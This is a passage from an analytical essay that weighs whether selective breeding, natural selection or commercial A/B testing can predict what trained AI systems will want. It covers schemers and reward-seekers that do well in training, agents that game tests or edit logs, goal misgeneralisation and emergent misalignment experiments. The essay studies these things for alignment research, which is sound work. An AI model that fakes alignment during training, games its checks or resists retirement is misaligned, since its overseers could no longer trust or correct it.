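In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), Belyaev believed that tameness had determined how well animals adapted to life among people. Behaviour depends on hormones and brain chemistry, so he expected selecting for tameness to change the foxes' bodies too.

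Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from Soviet fur farms. Experimenters put a gloved hand into each cage, watched how the fox reacted and, according to *Human Social Evolution*, bred from about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation. In the sixth generation, 2 per cent of the foxes eagerly sought human contact, and the team called these foxes "elite". The share later reached about 70 per cent, by Trut's account in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. *Human Social Evolution* also lists other changes, including floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and legs, new coat patterns, a less strictly seasonal mating pattern and a less active stress-hormone system.

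If selection for tameness caused all of these changes, then breeding for one trait changes a set of others too. The mathematics allows for this, as when selection for long legs also lengthened arms.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute the package. The foxes weren't wild to begin with. Their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s, partly for unusual coats. A photograph from 1922 shows a farmer there with a tame fox in his arms. White patches and the occasional floppy ear were also present on those farms long before Belyaev began. The published rates are less dramatic than the usual story, too:

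| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

If the same genes caused both tameness and these traits, the tamest individuals should be the most likely to have the traits, but Lord and colleagues found no data on whether they were. They also point out that chance can produce large differences between small populations. With 30 fathers and 100 mothers in every generation, the frequency of a gene variant that starts at 10 per cent would typically change by about 7 percentage points over ten generations through chance alone.

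Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, rejects the criticism, though she accepts that a few of the original farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, objects that their criteria are so strict that they exclude features found in nearly all domestic animals. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports the critics. It compares a small number of skulls and finds that wild foxes differ more from both groups of farm foxes than the two farm groups differ from each other. The change in behaviour is therefore well established, but it is doubtful that a fixed set of bodily changes comes with it.

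The history also helps explain why the foxes became tame so quickly. Belyaev was selecting among differences that already existed. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. Post-training likewise works fastest on behaviour the pretrained model already produces occasionally.

Selective breeding hardly changes some traits. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a study in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people. The birds became calmer and explored less, but were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) gives the more worrying example of cattle, sheep and pigs, which still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication.

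A developer therefore can't infer much about a model's other traits from success on the selected one. Training a model to be polite might also make it less honest, if the two traits share a cause inside the network, or it might leave a tendency from pretraining unchanged. The foxes' keepers could see side effects such as curly tails, but a developer has to test a model to find out whether training has changed what it would do with access to a bank account.

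### Orange tigers

A staff member at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied to Christiano with the example of tigers. Tigers look bright orange to us, but they blend into green undergrowth for deer and other prey, which can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but did not constrain how they look to humans. Similarly, developers' tests constrain only the traits they detect, and a model may be strange in every other respect.

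The same staff member adds that breeders begin with an animal they know. A dog breeder can change a dog only so much, and generations of experience have shown roughly how dogs vary. Even so, breeding bulldogs and pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. Developers start from random parameters and don't have that kind of experience.

One critic answered that training is easier to steer than breeding, because developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs. Training has produced language models that speak perfect English, which no one could breed a dog to do. This is a good answer for abilities and behaviour that developers can describe, but it doesn't help with a trait they haven't thought of, since nobody writes examples for that. The same exchange includes a dispute about whether networks favour simple solutions, which would limit how strange their untested behaviour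 could be.

I think the tiger example shows that there is a risk but not how large it is. An unmonitored trait can take any form, and most forms are harmless. A tiger's colour matters only if a creature that sees orange comes along. Developers can also add a test and retrain the model once they find a blind spot, but they have to find it before it does serious damage.

Every friendly dog has lived under human control, so breeders have never seen how a dog would behave if it were smarter and more powerful than its owner. The record of dogs therefore supports a prediction about AI only while people remain in charge. Christiano's version tries to avoid this problem by raising ability gradually, with friendly and capable breeders checking every step. That helps if small gains in power reveal small problems first, but it fails if an AI behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending,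 as Bensinger's general might.

A dog also doesn't know what its breeder is selecting for. In the same list, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable AI could do well in training with almost any motives, because doing well would preserve its influence. An animal that understood the breeding programme could fake tameness when the breeder tested it. The breeding comparison therefore gets weaker as models come to understand their own training.

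### When does natural selection apply to AI?

The selective breeding comparison has so far treated a single developer as the breeder. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, looks at the whole population of AI systems and argues that natural selection will act on it whatever any one developer does. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread.

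Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Browsers differed, each version built on the last, and users abandoned those that worked badly. Internet Explorer disappeared even though Microsoft had tied it to its own products, and its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions just as easily. Companies offer different models, and the more successful ones get more copies and more imitators. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because its developers reuse designs, data and training environments.

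These conditions are very easy to satisfy, so meeting them reveals little. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between clear and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, which differ along several dimensions. In a clear case, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Beetles and bacteria are clear cases. Empires are marginal because the successful ones grow without having offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

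Boudry and Friederich place AI towards the marginal end. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model has no clear line of ancestors. Developers also make large planned changes between models, whereas mutations are mostly small and blind. Neither difference is much of a safeguard against selection for bad traits. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and they evolve very effectively. A planned change might even speed up selection for a bad trait if that trait sells. Boudry and Friederich's main argument is about who does the selecting.

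### Will competition favour selfish AIs?

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Similarly, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. This spreads the killers' genes, but the lions don't need to think about genes to do it.

He expects competition to have a similar effect on AI. Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more. As agents go for months without obvious mistakes, companies stop checking their work, because checking costs money. Firms that keep checking lose business to firms that don't. One careful developer can't prevent this, since others will release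 less scrupulous systems that outcompete its own. Generations of AI could also pass in minutes, so selection would have far more opportunities to act than it does on animals.

The economist Tyler Cowen complains in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks reaches an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although biology and economics are full of them. Even a very simple model makes it clearer what the argument depends on. Suppose rule-breaking agents would grow 5 per cent faster each month than honest ones, but people catch and withdraw some of them:

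| Share caught each month | Growth relative to honest agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 | they die out |
| 4.8% | 1.05 × 0.952 = 1.00 | their share stays the same |
| 2% | 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 | they go from 1% to half the market in about 160 months |

Selection operates in all three rows, so knowing that AI systems undergo selection isn't enough to tell which agents win. That depends on how much agents gain by breaking rules and how often people catch them. Hendrycks expects agents to get better at deceiving people and companies to cut back on oversight, and both changes would lower the share caught.

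Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep the penalty high. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which dogs under a breeder also meet, but then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for blind selection. People usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't breed from it, and most dogs are gentle as a result. They think AI development so far resembles domestication, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since an army could select AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness.

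Competition doesn't have to make products dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to what some early critics predicted. Boudry adds that even governments in an arms race want weapons that obey them, so they have little reason to select for AI that might turn on its makers.

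The airline comparison works because a plane crash is public and investigators can usually find out why it happened. When an AI agent quietly misleads its customers' competitors, there is no public event to investigate, and the people harmed may not be the people who pay for the agent. Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI systems are opaque and have an unusually wide range of uses. They reply that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and this was still not blind selection. That is true, but they also mention that some potato varieties became poisonous along the way, and a farmer who selected for size had no protection against this until somebody fell ill.

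They also discuss an AI that hides its selfishness because it understands what developers select for. They suspect this argument is circular, since an AI with a selfish reason to deceive must already be selfish. This seems too quick, because selection explains why a variant spreads, not where it first comes from, and a model could pick up a habit of hiding failures simply because apparent success earned reward. Their second reply is better. Natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations of AI without developers noticing and selecting against it at any stage. A single capable model that deceives its developers would also be dangerous, but explaining it doesn't require a theory of evolution.

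### Commercial selection

Karpathy describes a pressure that doesn't fit neatly into either side of this argument. He thinks "commercial evolution" shapes language models much more than biological evolution does. Companies increasingly use A/B tests to choose between versions of a model, giving each version to a different group of users and comparing measures such as the number of daily users. Karpathy expects this to make models flatter people.

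Suppose a company gives a blunt version of its AI system to one million people and a flattering version to another million, and 50 per cent of the first group return the next day, compared with 50.5 per cent of the second. With so many users, that gap is far too large to be chance. If the company keeps whichever version brings more people back, it selects for flattery, even if nobody there wanted flattery or knew the versions differed in that way.

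Darwin's category of "unconscious selection" covers this case. It falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and describes how people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best, without planning the result. Boudry and Friederich mention the category, but their argument depends on selectors with foresight, and a company that follows a daily count of users may not have any. However, flattery isn't the drive for power that Hendrycks fears. A flattering model does well on the company's measure of success, which the company can change.

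The same mechanism could favour something closer to self-preservation. If users protest when a developer tries to retire a model they are attached to, the developer may keep it running. Models that people grow attached to would then last longer, whether or not they tried to. Hendrycks similarly suggests that AI systems may take on human traits that appeal to our compassion.

### When would breeding become natural selection?

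Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds freely has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. If systems copied themselves without supervision, passed on their differences and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could act on them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous, because selection would favour systems that resisted being switched off.

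A program that spreads across the internet in identical copies is a security problem, but natural selection can't act on it because the copies don't differ. An AI that designs its successor according to a plan isn't an example of natural selection either, because it selects with foresight, as a breeder does. People would then have to worry about the AI's goals.

AI may take over the breeder's job in stages. It already produces many of the variations by writing code, while people still decide which models to release. If AI systems also wrote the tests, graded the candidates and approved the winner, people would keep formal control of reproduction but have little actual control, even if no system had escaped.

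The clearest evidence of a move towards natural selection would be copies that run without anyone's permission, differ in ways they pass on to further copies, and become more common because of those differences despite people's efforts to remove them. In a market, it would be a trait that developers, customers and regulators all test for and reject, but that keeps spreading because the systems that have it win more business. With flattery, for example, selective breeding is the better comparison if flattery declines across the industry once companies start to penalise it, and market competition is the better one if companies that penalise it lose so many users that they give up. One would have to measure flattery in ordinary use as well as in the companies' own tests, since a model that flatters people only when nobody is testing it would make the companies' efforts look successful.

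## Can selection pressure predict what a trained system will want?

Breeders, markets and training algorithms all select for what a system does, and several different motives can produce the same behaviour. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against the common view that reinforcement learning should produce models that want reward because it favours models that get a lot of it.

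### What does reward do to a model?

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button that gives it a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the AI works, its network computes things like where the rubbish is and how to grip it. The reward strengthens those computations, so the AI gets better at tidying and does it more often. If the AI later discovers that the button produces the reward, it could press the button itself, and the reward would make it press the button more in future. But its training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to start. If the AI cares about clean floors, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so might make it care about buttons instead.

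Some textbook theorems seem to contradict this by guaranteeing that a learning method will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. They assume that the learner eventually takes account of every possible action. If people learned like that, Turner says, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take a very pleasant drug if one existed there. Real learners never try most of the actions open to them, and training can't reinforce an action that never happens.

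Turner also answers the argument from selection. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. He adds the familiar counterexample of human evolution. It refutes the rule that selecting for something always produces a system that seeks it, but it doesn't show that training will never produce a system that seeks reward.

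Part of Turner's 2022 argument fits language models poorly. He assumed that an AI would acquire other goals before it had any concept of reward, as children love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped this assumption and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. His original essay also noted that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking, because solving mazes and writing sonnets can both reinforce thoughts about reward, but only solving mazes reinforces thoughts about mazes.

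### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris fit these competing arguments into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They start from cognitive patterns, their term for computations inside a model that affect its actions, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, reach for it". When training reinforces the behaviour that a pattern causes, the pattern gains influence, meaning that the model's actions depend on it more.

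To predict which patterns will have influence once a model is deployed, one draws a diagram of causes and effects. In one example, a coding agent's actions determine how many tests its program passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. The reward is the sum of these two numbers. It determines which patterns keep their influence in deployment, and that influence affects later events in the world. One then asks what an agent with each possible motive would do, and how much that would help the motive survive training.

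Suppose that one of ten tests contains a mistake, so a correct program fails it, and that the reward model gives up to one point but prefers programs with boastful comments:

| What the agent is trying to do | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program the user wanted | 9 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Pass the tests | 10 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Pass the tests and please the reward model | 10 | 1 | 11 |
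| Get as much reward as possible | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Be deployed, in order to make paperclips later | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Three very different agents can earn the maximum reward in training. One has a mixture of narrow motives that together happen to match the reward. Another seeks reward itself. It is one type of what Mallen and Shlegeris call a fitness-seeker, an agent that pursues its own selection or a close cause of it. The third, a schemer, does whatever training rewards because it must survive training to achieve what it wants.

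The motive the developers intended comes last because the reward is flawed. They could correct the faulty test, or they could use inoculation prompting, which means telling the agent during training that it may write special code just to satisfy a test. An agent that simply follows instructions would then write such code too, and training would no longer select against its obedience.

A motive can also stop leading to reward as the agent's options change. An agent that wants a high number in the training logs will write good code if that is the only way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the logs, it may do that instead. The edited number doesn't affect training, so the motive loses influence.

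### How the three agents differ

The three top-scoring agents would behave differently if their developers gave them an "honest test", a truthful offer of high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train this behaviour away. The schemer declines because it wants to be deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes another type that would decline, an agent that wants influence in deployment for its own sake. Developers who retrain a model until it passes honest tests may therefore remove only the motives that are easy to notice. If every version fails, they have to choose between releasing a model they know is misaligned, training against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors.

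Even "reward" can mean more than one thing. Many training methods reinforce each action according to its return, which is the reward that follows it, with later reward counting for less. Suppose reward one step later counts for half, and an agent can have 3 now or 5 at the next step. An agent that wants the largest total reward waits for the 5, but the return from waiting is only 2.5, so training favours an agent that takes the 3. When the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, as is common for language models, the two agents act alike, so training favours neither.

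### What selection leaves undecided

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayes' rule. Training favours some motives over others, but the outcome also depends on how likely the network was to develop each motive in the first place. We can get a rough idea of how the two combine by applying the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty to motives instead of replies. The intended motive earns 1.3 less than the best ones. If it starts with ten times the weight of one of those rivals, it ends with 73 per cent of their combined weight at β = 1 and 43 per cent at β = 0.5. So a large enough head start can make up for a flawed reward if the training isn't too intense. The three best motives all earn 11, so the formula multiplies their weights by the same factor, and further training doesn't change the odds between them.

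Reward alone can't settle how likely training is to produce narrow motives, a reward-seeker or a schemer, and there are arguments for each. Every task reinforces a general motive, whereas a narrow one is reinforced only on the tasks it applies to. When a model meets an unfamiliar task, its narrow motives may not help, but a reward-seeker or a schemer can work out what will score well. On the other hand, developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. Narrow motives are also quicker to act on. A schemer that wants paperclips has to reason that it must be deployed to make them, and that it must score well to be deployed. Redwood Research suggests that if the first part of this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may gradually disappear and leave a plain reward-seeker.

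The framework can describe any behaviour. If a model always closes its brackets, one can say it has a motive to close them. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as an advantage, because the framework can then cover both habits and long-term plans. But it also means that the framework as a whole, like Frank's law, can't be wrong. Its predictions depend on the diagram and starting odds someone puts into it.

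It also assumes that the order of events in training doesn't matter much. But an agent that gets caught using a trick early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Mallen added in 2026 that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. He thinks reflection might turn out to be the main influence on what advanced AIs want. He points out that culture, as well as selection on our ancestors' behaviour, has done a lot to shape human motives.

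Where the model applies, selection can rule out motives that score badly. We need to know a network's inductive bias to predict which of the remaining motives it will learn.

### Does it help to count the possible goals?

Some people try to predict what a trained system will want by counting the possible goals that would make it behave well in training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in a report on scheming. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could give a capable AI a reason to behave well in training, but only a few goals would lead it to do so without scheming. Because possible schemers outnumber non-schemers, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, that we should take the possibility seriously because there are many ways to become a schemer.

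Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so only a tiny fraction of the functions that fit those examples add correctly. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, but it gets them right.

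This happens even though bad solutions exist. Researchers have deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were close, in parameter space, to ones that SGD finds. In one case, SGD passed through a region full of such bad solutions and ended at a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time.

Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that creationists use the same style of argument. They count the possible proteins, note that hardly any work, and conclude that nothing could have found a working one by chance. But evolution doesn't draw proteins at random from the full list, and SGD doesn't draw functions that way either.

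Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre if every length is equally likely, but only one in eight does if every volume is equally likely. Counting goals has the same problem, because there is no agreed way to divide them up.

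### Counting settings instead

Evan Hubinger, who has used counting arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways of building a system, and that a simple function can be built in many more ways than a complicated one. Suppose a network stores 1,000 bits, and memorising a set of addition examples takes 600 of them. The other 400 can have any values, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorise the examples. If a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings add correctly. Counting settings therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, for much the same reason that solutions with more room around them are more probable.

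Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment on the article that the counting argument and the argument from simplicity are the same argument. A calculation like the one above shows what it depends on when applied to goals. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the goal that the developers intended. A schemer can have any goal, so those 20 bits can take any value. But it also needs k bits to specify the extra machinery for working out that it should behave well for now. There are then 2^(20 − k) times as many settings for schemers as for the intended system. That is about a thousand times as many if k is 10, but only about a thousandth as many if k is 30.

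Nobody knows these numbers for a real network, but much of the disagreement is about them. Belrose and Pope in effect think k is large. Scheming seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour when a subtle clue shows that the AI could escape, but networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Byrnes thinks k is small for a very powerful AI, because such a system would need the ability to plan and deceive anyway. He accepts that the counting argument is negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme. The 20 bits are also in doubt, because a model that already has a concept of what its user wants may need only a few bits to point to it.

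Carlsmith's own reply was that even if SGD avoids memorising, that doesn't show it avoids schemers, unless the same bias is responsible for both. He compared this to guessing where a man called Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Chinese food is a reasonable guess. Learning that he went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't tell us much about where he eats.

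This seems right, but it means the counting argument carries little weight once we know anything about the bias. It also counts against Belrose and Pope's own estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance or less of arising spontaneously, because success at sums and classification can't justify a number that low.

Belrose and Pope also question whether there is a fact about a system's goals beyond its behaviour. They discuss an old puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots, when nearly all the dots it meets are flies. They answer that selection doesn't have to settle this, because evolution only needed frogs that behaved well in situations they were likely to meet, and developers only need the same from AI. That is a good answer for likely situations, but it fails in unusual ones, such as when someone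 dangles black beads in front of the frog.

### Simple solutions that nobody intended

Zack Davis, who writes about AI online, had a related argument with the MIRI staff member who gave the orange tiger example. In an essay for general readers, the staff member had drawn the developers' tests as a few lines and the trained AI as a shape that has to fit them. Many shapes fit the lines equally well, and most look nothing like the one the developers had in mind.

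Davis objected that the drawing makes every shape look equally likely, even though networks are biased towards simple functions. If training were as unpredictable as the drawing suggests, it would be hard to explain how developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Davis also cited signs that training is fairly regular. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data learned such similar internal representations that one network could use another's without further training. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though the wider ones can represent more functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

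Davis thinks the hard part is choosing the training data, because developers don't know what data would make the simplest fitting shape the one they want.

The staff member agreed that the bias is real but doubted that it is strong enough to solve the problem. A colleague at MIRI had a better reply. Training data may contain regularities that people can't see, and a network that fits them in the simplest way could still look very strange to us. Davis accepted that this happens. Image classifiers often make absurd mistakes when someone changes a picture very slightly. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that this is often because the classifier has learned patterns its developers didn't intend, which help to predict the label but mean nothing to people.

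A bias towards simplicity can therefore make an unintended goal more likely. In the coding example, "make every test pass" is a shorter rule than "write what the user wanted, even if a test is wrong", and it also earns more reward. If the people who rate a model's answers consistently prefer confident ones, the simplest rule that predicts their ratings will include that preference. A network with a stronger bias towards simplicity would learn such rules more reliably.

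The evidence for the bias comes mostly from sums, pictures and other tasks where researchers can check the answers. It doesn't show whether "help the user" or "get the user's approval" is simpler for a language model, because that depends on the concepts the model already has. Davis thinks people can look at the training data and get a fair idea of what today's language models will learn. He doesn't expect this to last once AI systems train other AI systems on data they produce too fast for anyone to read.

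## What do experiments on trained models show about goals and generalisation?

Theory doesn't yet show whether "help the user" is a simpler rule for a network than "get the user's approval", but researchers can test questions of this kind. They train a model in conditions where two goals earn the same score, then change the conditions so that the goals lead to different actions.

### A coin at the end of the level

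Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and reaching it was the only way to earn reward. Once the agents could reach the coin reliably, the researchers moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

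This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward here was correct. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which the feedback was flawed, so the model got better at convincing people its answers were right but no better at answering correctly.

An agent that runs past the coin still hits it quite often by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

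It is also doubtful whether running right counts as a learned goal, since an agent can do it without representing any outcome. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains its path better than an undirected policy does. This criterion tests behaviour, so it does not establish what the network computes.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. But agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

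Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison with human evolution. The comparison gives reason to expect this kind of result, and another of their games fits it even more closely. Agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

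However, a similar result can have a different cause. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), goal-like objects with no use in the task also affected a language-model agent's behaviour. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress from its training data, in which keys in games usually matter.

The energy comparison offers an explanation of the coin and cheese results. An agent that always runs to the right misses a randomly placed coin about 45 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of 100,000 training levels have random coins, it misses about 900 of them. In the free-energy formula, the loss from these misses grows in proportion to the number of levels, while the advantage of a simpler solution grows only with the logarithm of that number. An agent that heads for the corner of a maze loses less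 reward, because it still ends up near the cheese. *Patterning* suggests that learning may therefore favour "go to the corner" over "go to the cheese", even when the simpler rule earns somewhat less reward.

Nobody predicted the outcome this way in advance, though. That would have required measuring how much room each solution has.

### One goal after another

Language models go through several stages of training, so it matters whether a later stage replaces what an earlier one taught. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. After training, Brown and Young gave each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per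 pair.

The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted which object an agent chose more often in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training had not rewarded this consistency, because it had only ever given the agents one object to pursue.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. None of the analogies deals with shape or colour, and the two results together suggest that even a general rule about networks may not be enough to predict which one an agent will follow.

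Early goals also had a lasting effect. An agent that learned to reach red crosses and then red rings ended up valuing red more, and rings less, than one whose first goal was not red. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Human evolution and breeding both suggest that old drives will persist, as with the cattle that still fight for their lives. The state of a physical system at equilibrium doesn't depend on how it got there, so the result counts against comparing training to a system that has fully settled and fits the comparison with a metal that cooled too fast to reach equilibrium.

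Brown and Young could also predict much of this by simulating how training would change a few numbers that represented an agent's preferences. The simulation predicted the choices of real agents well, including agents with types of training history that Brown and Young had not used to fit it. Preferences were therefore predictable in this small world, although Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's eventual preferences practically impossible to predict. But every object in that world had only a colour and a shape, and nobody has a comparable list of the features that a language model might come to value.

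### From insecure code to villains

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. This effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds, is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

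The effect isn't limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The team also rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned, although a reward carries far less information than a complete example.

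Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most important was a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in well-behaved models and got up to 62 per cent misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

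A simple calculation shows how training a model on insecure code could make it broadly malicious. Suppose that before this training the model gives a weight of 98.9 per cent to a helpful assistant, 1 per cent to a malicious character and 0.1 per cent to an assistant that is helpful except when writing code. Only the last two would give users insecure code without telling them. Training on examples of this raises both weights by the same factor, so the malicious character still has ten times the weight of the assistant that misbehaves only in code. If the examples instead show a user asking for insecure code for a class, the helpful assistant would write it too, and the weights hardly change. The numbers are invented, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

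The fox experiment is the closest precedent among the analogies. If breeding for tameness really changed the foxes' ears and coats, training a model on one trait might also change others, though nobody could have predicted from the foxes that a model trained on bad car advice would suggest robbing a bank. The analogy with human evolution would suggest a lasting taste for something close to what training rewarded, such as insecure code, but not admiration for Nazis. Physicists' methods help with the timing. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which the model learned misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The size of the gradient peaked well before the behaviour changed, so developers could use the peak as a warning that a change was coming, but not to predict what the change would be.

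Researchers still disagree about how lasting the effect is. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again.

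Attempts to prevent or remove misalignment can also leave some that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the usual tests, but 22 per cent of the time when told to answer in a format that resembled code. Training the model on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code left a similar weakness. The educational examples, which had seemed harmless in 2025, also made a newer model, GPT-4.1, misbehave when a prompt resembled them.

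In terms of the arithmetic above, the model had learned to act as a villain in some settings and as a helpful assistant in others. A developer who tested it only in settings where it acted as a helpful assistant would conclude that the problem was gone.

### When a model learns to cheat

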